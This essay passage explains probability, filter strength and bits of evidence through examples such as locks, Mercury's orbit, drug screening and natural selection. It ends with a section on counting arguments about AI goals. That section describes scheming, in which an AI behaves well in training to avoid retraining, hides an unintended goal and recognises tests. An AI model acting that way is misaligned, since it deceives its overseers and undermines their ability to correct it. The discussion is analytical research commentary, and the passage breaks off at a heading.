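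A defender of Dembski could reasonably ask where the clustering came from, since the laws of physics needn't have allowed it. But the claim that the filter is rare among all conceivable filters gives a probability only under some measure on filters, and choosing that measure raises the same difficulties as choosing one for outcomes. Häggström also offers an ordinary explanation for clustering, which is that similar causes tend to have similar effects. For example, a small change to a gene usually leaves most of the organism's chemistry unchanged.

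*A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), a post on The Panda's Thumb, points out how much Dembski and Marks concede. On their account, the information lies in how fitness changes between neighbouring genotypes, and natural selection transfers it to the organisms. Natural selection still works even if a designer arranged these fitness differences in advance, so the disagreement is now about why the fitness landscape has its shape, not whether evolution can climb it.

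The step from there to a designer needs its own support. In an early paper, *Reviving the Argument from Design*, Dembski rightly says that an argument for design must show both that a designer explains the order in nature and that explanations without one are inadequate. The arithmetic of searches shows neither, because it applies to every filter, whether or not a mind produced it. It applies to designers too. If a good filter is rare among possible filters, a designer who wants this particular target is presumably rare among possible designers, and we should ask what favoured that one. If the designer needs no further explanation, it is unclear why a regularity of physics should need one.

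Dembski tries to connect information with minds by saying that "intelligence acts by changing probabilities". His example is Michelangelo's *David*, where the marble was likely to stay as it was until Michelangelo decided to carve it. *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* replies that Michelangelo acted with a hammer and chisel, and that his thoughts alone would have left the marble unchanged. A high filter strength doesn't show that a mind was at work either, since the energy slope of a folding protein also has a high filter strength.

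Dembski's argument is stronger when he answers critics who say that evolution has no targets except those people choose afterwards. He replies that whether a polymer has a certain strength is an objective fact. That strength counts as an independent target because a chemist can set it before making any polymers. The reply works less well for a whole animal, such as a rabbit, because nobody specified it in advance.

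He still defends the principle, which ID the Future's podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) presents as the claim that a search redistributes information from existing sources and doesn't create it from nothing. That description fits the thief with the owner's slip, since the information on the slip came from the owner's memory. But a guard who wants to know whether the lock will open should ask where the thief got the slip. The guard would be wrong to expect the thief to fail just because 4,999 of every 5,000 possible slips are useless.

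## Whether added assumptions can supply the missing filter

If nobody can point to a filter, someone who expects a hit may still assume there is one. Suppose a lock has twenty switches, each up or down, and opens for only one of the 2^20 settings (about a million). A machine that nobody understands is about to set the switches once. An onlooker assumes that the machine contains a hidden program that steers it to the right setting, and so predicts that the lock will open.

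Such a program would be a 20-bit filter. But the onlooker invented it to suit the prediction, and could just as easily have invented a program for any other setting. Let *c* be the probability that the machine contains some program of this kind, and suppose that the programs for all 2^20 settings are equally plausible. The probability that the lock opens is then

*c* × 2^-20 + (1 − *c*) × 2^-20 = 2^-20.

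The first term covers a machine with the right program, and the second covers a machine that has no program but happens to pick the right setting. Since *c* cancels out, even proof that the machine contains a program wouldn't help. Like the thief who draws a slip of paper blindly, the onlooker has only moved the improbability, here from the setting to the program. Philosophers call an assumption *ad hoc* if someone adds it only to save a conclusion and it has no independent support.

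The onlooker needs evidence for this program in particular. A test might be 1,000 times more likely to come out positive if the machine contains the right program than if it doesn't. If we already know that the machine has some program, one positive result from such a test raises the probability that it has the right one from 1 in 1,048,576 to about 1 in 1,050. That recovers 10 of the 20 bits. A second independent positive result would raise the probability to 49 per cent, and a third to 99.9 per cent.

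Background knowledge can also narrow the possibilities, as it did for the passer-by who saw the woman with the shopping. If the lock's owner built the machine to open her own lock, the chance that it has the right program might be 1 in 8. Assuming that it does then adds 3 bits of information instead of 20, and one positive test makes that assumption very likely.

### Why extra details make a prediction less probable

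Adding a mechanism to a prediction makes the prediction more specific. "The lock will open because of a hidden program" can be true only if "the lock will open" is also true, so the longer claim can't be more probable. This is the *conjunction rule*. For any two claims, P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*), where P(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* if *A* is true. Since P(*B* | *A*) can't exceed one, *A* and *B* together are never more probable than *A* alone.

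People often judge a claim to be more likely when it has more details. *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a bright, outspoken and politically active woman of 31. People overwhelmingly judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, argues that people should feel every added detail as a burden. According to a short Alignment Forum entry, also titled *Burdensome Details*, we need enough evidence to pin down each detail we claim, but can leave open the details we make no claim about.

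A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people sometimes estimate a conditional probability by mistake. In a 1982 experiment, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to the break alone. They may have been estimating how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded. The onlooker at the lock could make the same mistake by noticing that the lock is certain to open if the machine has the right program, but overlooking how unlikely the machine is to have it.

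Another reader defended the forecasters, arguing that if they hadn't already thought of an invasion, the question would have alerted them to a plausible way for relations to break down. A proposed mechanism can be useful for the same reason. But anyone who finds the mechanism plausible should then raise her probability for the outcome overall, which must be at least as high as her probability that the outcome happens through that mechanism.

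A third reader offered a harder case. He gave a number about 180 digits long, claimed that one of its factors begins with a 2, and then named the factor. The second claim is more specific, but anyone with a computer can quickly check it by division, whereas finding the factor from scratch could take years of computing. Someone who had done the division could therefore be surer of the specific claim than she had been of the vague one. Another reader correctly answered that the result of the division is new evidence, and that it makes both claims certain. Details can be valuable because they give us something to check, but they don't make a claim more probable until someone has checked them.

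The conjunction rule also doesn't favour every theory with fewer parts. Sober, a philosopher of science, compares a theory that *A* and *B* both cause an effect with one that *A* causes it and *B* doesn't. The second theory has fewer causes, but that doesn't guarantee it is more probable, because it denies that *B* is a cause, while a theory about *A* alone would leave that open. The claim that the machine has no program is also a denial, so it needs its own support.

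### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers have twice proposed an unseen planet to save Newton's theory of gravity, with opposite results. In the 1840s, Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unknown planet was causing discrepancies in Uranus's motion. Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, looked where Leverrier suggested and found Neptune.

Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts over time, and the pull of the other planets could not explain about 43 arc-seconds of this shift per century. (An arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Some astronomers proposed a planet even closer to the Sun, which they named Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and interest faded.

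Neptune and Vulcan both began as assumptions added to remove a discrepancy. Vulcan was a reasonable suggestion, since the discovery of Neptune had just shown that unseen planets can disturb the orbits of known ones. But searches found Neptune and not Vulcan. Leverrier had used the motion of Uranus to work out where Neptune should be, so that motion couldn't also confirm his answer, but Galle's observation was new evidence. If a planet had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the right place by accident, finding it there gave about 10 bits of support. If a search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real Vulcan, each independent failure would divide the odds that Vulcan existed by ten.

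The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientist may add an assumption to a theory only if doing so makes the theory easier to test. By that rule, both planets were acceptable proposals, since both gave astronomers something to look for. Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's account, also asked whether any of the new predictions came true, and by this standard only Neptune succeeded. Scientists can use Popper's rule to help decide which additions deserve a search, and Lakatos's to help decide which to keep relying on afterwards.

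### What an adjustable explanation costs

Other proposals to explain Mercury's orbit had the same weakness as the onlooker's program, because they could be adjusted to fit almost any observation. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) lists several. One was a ring of matter around the Sun, which could be given whatever mass and position the observations required. Another was that the Sun was flattened, by whatever amount was needed. The astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to a power slightly different from 2, and that difference was also adjustable.

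Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, allowed no such adjustment. With the figures of the time, it predicted a shift of 42.9 arc-seconds per century. The observed value was 41.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.0, so the prediction was less than one standard deviation away.

Jefferys and Berger use these figures to compare Einstein's theory with a "fudged" version of Newton's. Before anyone measures the shift, the fudged theory has to spread its probability over all the values it could accommodate. They use a bell curve centred on zero, since Newton's theory works well elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds. A much larger effect would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. The comparison then takes three steps:

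1. Under Einstein's theory, the probability density at the observed value of 41.6 is 0.16. (A density is a probability per arc-second.)
2. Under the fudged theory, it is only 0.0056, because most of the curve covers values that astronomers didn't observe.
3. Dividing the first density by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 28.6 in Einstein's favour, or 4.8 bits.

If somebody adjusted the fudged theory after seeing the measurement, it could match 41.6 exactly. Its density at 41.6 would then be 0.20, so it would appear to fit slightly better than Einstein's theory. But before the measurement its density there was about 35 times lower, and this factor is the penalty for the adjustment. Jefferys and Berger describe such a penalty as automatic, because it doesn't depend on giving simpler theories a higher prior probability.

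The ratio depends on how widely the fudged theory spreads its probability, so they tried every standard deviation and found that the ratio never falls below 27.76 to 1. Even if the curve isn't bell-shaped, the ratio is at least 15 to 1, as long as the curve is symmetrical and falls away on both sides of zero. In this case, then, their conclusion holds despite most of the doubt about how to choose a measure. But someone who initially put the odds at 100 to 1 against Einstein's theory would still have thought the fudged theory more likely.

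A filter that makes a sharp prediction avoids this problem. Publishers of mathematical tables used to protect their work by randomly rounding up or down the numbers that ended in 5. A table with 1,000 entries has about 100 of these, so there are 2^100 possible patterns. Jefferys and Berger calculate that a rival publisher's table is 2^100 times more likely to have the same pattern if the rival copied it than if the match is a coincidence. Copying is a very strong filter, but nobody had to adjust it to fit the rival's table, because the original table already determined which pattern copying would produce. A claim that the rival was born with a preference for exactly this pattern would gain nothing from the match, just like the suspicion that somebody had rigged a machine to show 4816.

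Evidence can also support an adjustable explanation after someone has adjusted it. For example, once astronomers have used observations of Mercury to fix the mass of a ring around the Sun, they can check the ring's predicted effects on other planets. Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who still favoured the ring theory in 1921, made serious errors in working out these effects. Harold Jeffreys replied that there wasn't enough matter near the Sun for the theory to work.

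### Requirements that conflict and requirements that come together

A prediction's list of desirable features can also contain a hidden assumption. Yudkowsky has argued that optimists about advanced AI combine features that sound good separately, without describing a mechanism that could have them all. He thinks any consistent account of the mechanism would lead to a less optimistic forecast. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in an online exchange with the forum user Vaniver.

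Vaniver found the claim persuasive partly because of a past mistake about Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting system of a certain kind can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver had refused to believe the theorem until somebody asked for a complete voting rule, and then found that the conditions couldn't be combined. Shah accepted the abstract point but thought it was uninformative, because freely combining the most optimistic features would put the risk of disaster near zero, and his own estimate was already much higher.

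They then discussed estimating the probability of each feature and multiplying the estimates as if the features were independent. Vaniver pointed out that this gives a 25 per cent chance that a whole number is both even and odd. Shah answered that it also gives a 12.5 per cent chance that a number is both even and divisible by 4, which is too low because every multiple of 4 is even.

| Features of a whole number | Estimate from multiplying | True share |
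|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 25% | 0% |
| Even and divisible by 3 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Even and divisible by 4 | 12.5% | 25% |

Multiplying the probabilities of two features is right only if having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) states the general result that assuming independence can make the answer too low or too high. Shah concluded that he had no reason to expect the errors to be mainly optimistic.

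Vaniver replied that designers do tend to err that way, because an extra condition can never increase the number of designs that work. One example was a set of plans for growing meat in tanks. As Vaniver understood them, some projected improvements needed larger tanks and others smaller ones, but the plans assumed progress on all of them together. Shah agreed that his method would be too optimistic if he didn't know about such a conflict.

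He also agreed that the error becomes systematic when people search through many candidates. Someone who gave each number a 25 per cent chance of being both even and odd would expect a 94 per cent chance of finding such a number among ten. Looking at more numbers increases this false confidence. A designer who tries many combinations of features and keeps the most promising will therefore tend to choose ones with conflicts he has overlooked. Vaniver's warning applies well to that kind of search, but it doesn't show that a forecaster who multiplies probabilities once will usually be too optimistic.

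Shah's best example of the opposite error was OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota. Winning seemed to require planning far ahead, coordinating with teammates, understanding cause and effect, and coping with hidden information and a huge range of possible actions. People thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would do all of this. According to Shah, even OpenAI expected to need a special method for planning at several levels. But a standard learning algorithm was enough, with some adjustments to the rewards and varied training conditions, so acquiring all the abilities together was much easier than it had looked when they were considered separately.

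A claim that a target is small can also depend on assumptions about how its requirements are related. Twenty requirements with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of 2^-20 if they are independent. If they are always met together, the probability is one half, and if any two conflict, it is zero. For the lock, suppose that hidden rods join the switches in five groups of four, so that the switches in each group always move together into their right or wrong positions. The machine can then produce only 2^5 settings, so its chance of opening the lock is 1 in 32, and it needs only 4 bits of filtering for an even chance, not 19. Someone who expects a miss because the list of requirements is long is assuming that there are no rods, just as someone who expects a hit may be assuming a helpful program.

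Shah suggested several ways to reduce such errors. Forecasters can consider how compatible two features are, as well as how likely each is. They can describe one possible case in detail and look for contradictions. They can also replace features that share a cause with more nearly independent ones.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Requirements often come one after another, and forecasters then estimate the chance of passing each stage and multiply these chances together. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* recounts that he outlined "six stages of doom" awaiting the campaign. An even chance of surviving each of the six stages would give a 1.6 per cent chance of surviving them all.

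Trump won, and Silver published a long account of what had gone wrong, which Morris (2016) reported in Fortune. One unlikely win doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, but Silver himself decided that the figure had been too low. Quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he says that 10 or 15 per cent would have been entirely appropriate.

A candidate who survives the early stages has proved stronger than expected, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Suppose they were 50, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90 per cent, each given success in the stages before it. Their product is 13 per cent, about eight times the figure for six stages at 50 per cent each.

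Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Max Harms, an AI researcher, quotes his three reasons why such estimates come out too low:

- People don't revise the later probabilities enough after imagining that the earlier stages have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages aren't really necessary.
- They avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

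If the stages are all necessary and each probability takes account of the earlier stages, multiplying the probabilities gives exactly the probability that all the stages happen. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used this method to estimate the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill or disempower humanity. He gave a 90 per cent chance that people will build AI systems powerful enough to try, 30 per cent that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30 per cent that better methods also fail, 40 per cent that people don't shut the systems down after a warning, and 80 per cent that the systems can then succeed. The product is 2.6 per cent.

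In reply to the charge of fallacy, Bentham's Bulldog said he had made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubts that he adjusted the estimates enough, and adds that people could also cause a disaster by misusing a system that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8 per cent, so the two partly disagree about what the 2.6 per cent should cover. The adjustment matters more, because if the failure of ordinary training raised the probabilities of the next two failures from 30 and 40 per cent to 50 and 60, the product would rise to 6.5 per cent.

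The same method can make disaster look likely. Harms imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years, gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving advanced AI in each, and so puts the chance of disaster at 63 per cent. Using 99.9 per cent for every year would lower that to about 10 per cent, and nobody has a good reason to choose one number over the other for a year such as 2093. A character in the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* asks whether an argument for danger depends on 24 independent things that could go wrong, each with a 0.996 chance of going right. All 24 would go right about 91 per cent of the time. If a single precaution prevented either all 24 failures or none of them, that chance would be 99.6 per cent.

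## How to tell whether a filter is strong enough

Independence also determines how much a series of tests is worth. Suppose a laboratory wants a compound that blocks a particular enzyme. Its chemists can work out in five steps whether their tests are strong enough to find one:

1. **Fix the target.** Before testing anything, they write down how well a compound must block the enzyme to count as suitable.
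2. **Estimate *p* on more than one measure.** They think that 1 in 10,000 of the compounds in their own store is suitable. Among all the compounds they could buy, the share might be only 1 in 1,000,000.
3. **Compute the bits needed.** A compound from the store starts with odds of 1 to 9,999, so it needs 13.3 bits to reach even odds. A compound they buy might need 19.9 bits.
4. **Estimate the bits supplied.** Their test passes 99 per cent of suitable compounds and 1 per cent of the rest. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99, or 6.6 bits.
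5. **Check that the bits point at the target.** The percentages in step 4 must hold for this enzyme. If the chemists measured them on another enzyme, they may have a good filter for the wrong target.

Steps 3 and 4 measure changes in odds so that the bits from independent tests can be added. Filter strength is based on the change in probability instead. For example, raising the chance of hitting a 1-in-10,000 target to 50% takes 13.3 bits when measured by odds, but only 12.3 bits when measured as filter strength.

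### Several tests in a row

A single pass is much weaker evidence than the 99 per cent figure suggests. If the store holds a million compounds and the chemists' tests make independent errors, the numbers work out as follows:

| Tests passed | Suitable compounds left | Unsuitable compounds left | Chance that a remaining compound is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
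| Two | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | about 99% |

If only 1 compound in 1,000,000 is suitable, a compound that passes three tests has about a 49 per cent chance of being suitable, and the chemists need a fourth test to raise that to 99 per cent. Each further hundredfold drop in *p* requires roughly one more independent test.

Engineers use the same multiplication to get reliable results from unreliable equipment. MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, considers a disc drive that gets one binary digit in ten wrong. If the drive stores each digit three times, every copy that reads 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by nine, and every copy that reads 0 divides them by nine. A majority vote among the three copies cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. With about 60 copies, the error rate falls to 1 in 10^15.

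This works only if errors in the copies are independent. A scratch across all 60 copies would make the vote unreliable, and the chemists' tests can also share errors. If every unsuitable compound that passes the first test also passes the second, the second pass adds no evidence, and the chance that the compound is suitable stays at about 1 per cent.

Partly shared errors are nearly as damaging. Suppose the test detects a glow, and 1 unsuitable compound in 200 glows by itself, so it always passes. Repeating the test removes the other false passes, which are random, but never the glowing compounds. No number of passes can therefore give a likelihood ratio above 200, or 7.6 bits. A compound from the store could pass a hundred times and still have less than a 2 per cent chance of being suitable. The chemists would do better to use a test that doesn't depend on light.

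### Keeping the best of many draws

A filter can also work by producing many candidates and keeping one. Suppose somebody makes *n* independent draws, each with probability *p* of hitting the target, and keeps whichever draw she likes. The one she keeps can be a hit only if at least one of the *n* draws is a hit. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, *np*. Therefore

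*q* ≤ *np*, and log2(*q*/*p*) ≤ log2(*n*).

A million draws supply at most 19.9 bits, and fewer if the searcher can't recognise a hit perfectly. Each extra bit requires twice as many draws, so this method soon becomes impractical. Singling out one 12-letter password from 26^12 possibilities, or about 10^17, takes 56.4 bits. A thief who makes a million different guesses has about a 1 in 95 billion chance of finding the right one.

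If the login screen confirms each letter separately, like the lock with clicking dials, he needs at most 12 × 26 = 312 guesses. The bound still holds within each round, where choosing among 26 letters supplies up to 4.7 bits. But he keeps the letters he has found, so the factors from each round multiply. Twelve rounds multiply his chance of finding the password by 26^12, whereas 312 guesses at the whole password would multiply it by only 312.

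If the thief receives feedback, *k* yes-or-no answers supply at most *k* bits. There are at most 2^*k* possible series of answers, and each can lead him to only one final choice, so he can identify at most 2^*k* different passwords. If each question split the remaining letters roughly in half, he could find each letter in five answers and the whole password in 60.

How much the feedback helps depends mainly on how many letters he must get right before he hears anything:

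| Letters confirmed together | Most guesses needed for the whole password |
|---|---|
| 1 | 312 |
| 2 | 4,056 |
| 3 | 70,304 |
| 4 | about 1.4 million |
| 6 | about 620 million |
| 12 | about 10^17 |

To estimate how many bits a stepwise process supplies, we should look for the largest step it has to take without feedback. Protein folding and the weasel program succeed because their steps are small.

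### How fast natural selection gains information

Biologists' estimates of how many bits natural selection can supply differ enormously. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how improbable the genes would be to arise by chance. He argued that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. He estimated that animals had gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, or about one bit every five years.

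*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has *n* offspring, the long-term gain is at most about log2(*n*/2) bits per generation, so four offspring allow one bit and 16 allow three. This resembles the bound on keeping the best of many draws, since in a stable population only two of the *n* offspring replace their parents. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* does the same calculation and gets roughly one bit per generation for mammals, split among all the genes under selection.

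Worden counts only information that shows in an organism's body or behaviour. If a species starts with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and ends with only blue-eyed ones, it has gained one bit. He concludes that the human brain has gained very little design information in the past two million years compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. At one bit per generation and 25 years per generation, the gain would be at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

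Worden's paper is largely a reply to the model behind "Why have sex?", a chapter in MacKay's book. In this model, a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. According to Worden, MacKay found that such a population gains about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variety, and on the order of √*G* bits if parents also mix their genes. For humans, the gain with mixing could be as many as 10,000 bits per generation.

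The extra bits come from mixing genes. In a small example, a large population has genomes with 10,000 sites, each good or bad at random, so the average genome has 5,000 good sites. If the half with the most good sites survives in each generation and their genes mix freely, the average rises to about 5,040 after one generation and 5,320 after ten. A random genome has less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of having at least 5,320 good sites, but about half the population now does, so the filter strength is about 33 bits. Without mixing or mutation, ten rounds of halving would leave only the best 1 in 1,024 of the original genomes, a filter strength of 10 bits. Mixing does better because a child can combine good sites from both parents, and the next round of selection starts from these new combinations.

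One of Worden's two objections is that MacKay counts "fit" sites in the genome, which doesn't measure design information in the organism. The small version partly supports this objection. The 40 good sites gained in the first generation amount to only about one bit when measured by improbability, because about one random genome in five has at least 5,040 good sites. But the difference in definition doesn't explain the result after ten generations, when selection with mixing supplies more than three times as many bits on the same measure.

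Worden's other objection is that fitness doesn't add up site by site. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so he thinks fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is serious where a missing part is fatal, but weaker where each part makes a small difference, because ranking organisms by a product of positive factors gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The disagreement is partly about how many "letters" must be right before there is any feedback, and that number probably varies between traits.

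Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They compare how a population evolves under selection with how it would evolve without it, and express the difference in bits. In one generation, this difference can grow by at most

*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how far selection changes the choice of a single parent. If only the better half of the population breeds, *C* is one bit.

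The factor *N* makes this limit far looser than Kimura's or Worden's. Hledík and colleagues explain that the earlier limits came from models that left out chance, whereas real populations also drift at random. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a new version of a gene. By luck alone, that version has a 1 per cent chance of eventually taking over. If only its carrier may breed, takeover is certain, which gains 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6. But much of that cost goes into making the version spread quickly. Very weak selection changes which version eventually takes over at a lower cost per bit, and can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost.

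Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each, where the good version of each site multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection on each site was weak, but across all the sites it maintained about 88 bits of information despite mutation and chance. This supports the view that selection can still be effective when fitness effects multiply.

Their limit would allow humans to gain 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, in about a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and inefficient, and some may have reversed earlier gains. For step 4, one bit per generation is too low as a general ceiling, but using a higher figure requires evidence that many small differences each affected fitness. All these figures are upper limits, so they can show that selection was too weak to hit a target, but not that it was strong enough.

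### Outcomes that pass the same test

A filter can provide many bits and still not separate the target from its closest rivals. If two outcomes are equally likely to pass a test, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so a pass provides no bits for choosing between them, even if the test rejects almost everything else.

Suppose a school wants to find pupils who understand calculus, and only 1 pupil in 100 gets full marks in its exam. One in five of these pupils understands the subject, and the others have memorised the answers to past papers. If everyone who understands calculus gets full marks, selecting the pupils with full marks raises the share who understand it from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5, a filter strength of 6.6 bits. Adding more questions from past papers would make the exam harder for the rest of the school, but the pupils who understand calculus and those who memorised the answers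 would do equally well on them, so the share would stay at 1 in 5.

Exam marks are a *proxy*, something people measure because they can't measure the target directly. A proxy often works well at first, because it removes outcomes that score badly on it and also miss the target. It stops helping once all the remaining outcomes score well on it, whether or not they hit the target.

Selecting harder on a proxy can make things worse. Suppose the school prefers pupils who finish within half an hour, and 20 per cent of the memorisers do so but only 5 per cent of those who understand. Choosing the fast pupils divides the odds of understanding by four, which is a filter strength of −2 bits, and lowers the share who understand from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

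The school needs a test on which pupils who understand calculus and pupils who have memorised answers perform differently. If 90 per cent of those who understand can answer an unfamiliar question, but only 10 per cent of the memorisers can, a correct answer multiplies the odds that a pupil understands by nine. That is 3.2 bits, but it raises the chance that a pupil with full marks understands calculus from 20 to 69 per cent. Step 5 therefore requires listing the outcomes most easily confused with the target and estimating how often each would pass.

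### Rival targets and earlier predictions

One way to test an explanation of why a filter favours the target is to ask whether it would also have predicted a hit if the target had been different. Suppose a dowser claims that a forked stick leads her to underground water. An experimenter buries ten pipes, rolls a ten-sided die to choose one, and runs water through it. The dowser picks pipe 7 and is right. If she explains that the stick always pulls towards the old oak beside pipe 7, she would have picked that pipe wherever the water was, and would have missed if it had been in any other pipe.

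The other question is whether the explanation predicted any hits beforehand. If the dowser picks the right pipe out of ten in four trials out of four, her record can supply up to 13.3 bits, because guessing would do as well only once in 10,000 times. Four successes in 40 trials would supply nothing, since guessing produces that many on average. The experimenter therefore has to count every trial, including those the dowser later blames on bad weather.

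The baseline also matters when judging earlier predictions. If nine in ten wells strike water no matter where people drill, a successful well provides at most 0.15 bits of evidence in the dowser's favour.

### When the procedure fails

If nobody can estimate *p*, the procedure can sometimes still give a conditional answer. Three independent passes of the chemists' test multiply the odds that a compound is suitable by about 970,000, so the compound is then more likely than not to be suitable if *p* is above roughly 1 in 970,000. The chemists can therefore tell whether the test is strong enough without an exact *p*, unless reasonable measures give values of *p* on both sides of that threshold.

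Doubt about whether tests are independent weakens a filter more than people tend to expect. Suppose the chemists know how often each of their three tests goes wrong but think there is a 10 per cent chance that all three make exactly the same errors. If the tests were certainly independent, a compound from the store that passed all three would have a 99 per cent chance of being suitable. With the 10 per cent doubt, the chance is only about 9 per cent, and even a 1 per cent doubt would bring it down to 49 per cent. The drop is so large because an unsuitable compound is 10,000 times more likely to pass all three tests if they share their errors than if they are independent, so the passes are evidence of shared errors.

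A laboratory that tests thousands of compounds would soon discover if two of its tests made the same errors. If the errors were independent, only about 2 per cent of the compounds that pass the first test should pass the second, so a pass rate near 100 per cent would show that they are not. Someone judging a process that will run only once has no past results to check in this way.

The chemists could also try the whole series of tests on compounds they already know to be unsuitable. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 get through, they would need to test about 30,000 and see none pass. The number needed is inversely proportional to the false-pass rate they want to confirm. For a rate of 10^-30, they would need about 3 × 10^30 compounds, so they could never check the filter's strength directly. They would have to multiply the strengths of the separate stages, and would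 need some other reason, such as knowledge of how each stage works, to believe that the stages don't fail together.

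## The argument about which goals trained AI systems acquire

The chemists can test a compound on the enzyme they care about, but people who train an AI system also need to know how it will behave in situations they haven't tried, including some they could never safely try. These developers choose the system's training but don't write its goals. Some researchers use a counting argument to predict those goals. They reason that many goals would lead a system to do well in training and that the developers intended only a few of them, so the system will probably acquire a goal the developers didn't intend.

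A *neural network* is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training usually starts with random parameters and improves them by *gradient descent*. A computer measures the network's error on a few examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes, then repeats this with other examples. Many settings of the parameters fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. The setting that training reaches depends on the starting parameters, the network's structure and the details of the procedure. The procedure's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is its *inductive bias*. When developers train a system to act, they score its actions and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely.

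### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith asked whether training might produce a system that behaves well only because this serves some other goal. This is called *scheming*. For example, a system that wants to fill the world's computers with prime numbers might give helpful answers so that its developers don't retrain it, then pursue that goal once nobody could stop it.

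Carlsmith's strict counting argument, which *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes, has four steps:

1. A system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the current *episode*, the stretch of activity that training scores.
3. More of the possible systems that earn high reward are therefore schemers.
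4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument than to this version, because gradient descent might favour one kind of system regardless of how many systems of each kind are possible. The hazy argument is that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so unless we have reason to think training won't select a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

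One version of the argument concludes that we should expect a miss, while the other places the burden of proof on whoever expects a hit. Both assume that reward can't distinguish a successful schemer from a system with the intended goal, just as the school's exam couldn't distinguish pupils who understood calculus from those who had memorised the answers. If that is right, which one we should expect depends entirely on how common each kind of system was to begin with.

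### The version in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the AI being deceptive. In the book's online resources, they explain why an AI would steer towards anything other than what its developers trained it to steer towards: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a longer passage from the online supplement. According to that passage, many different goals could make a system enjoy playing a friendly role, these goals would generalise in very different ways, and most would end badly if a powerful system pursued them hard.

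The book compares training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left descendants but produced people who enjoy ice cream. People who eat ice cream aren't trying to deceive evolution. Similarly, a system could openly pursue an unintended goal throughout training without anyone noticing, because the goal led to the behaviour the developers wanted.

This means that showing scheming is unlikely does less to answer the book's argument. But it gives developers a better chance of finding the problem. A system that isn't hiding anything will reveal its unintended goal as soon as somebody tests it in a situation where that goal and the intended one lead to different actions, while a schemer may recognise the test and behave well.

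### The parallel argument about overfitting

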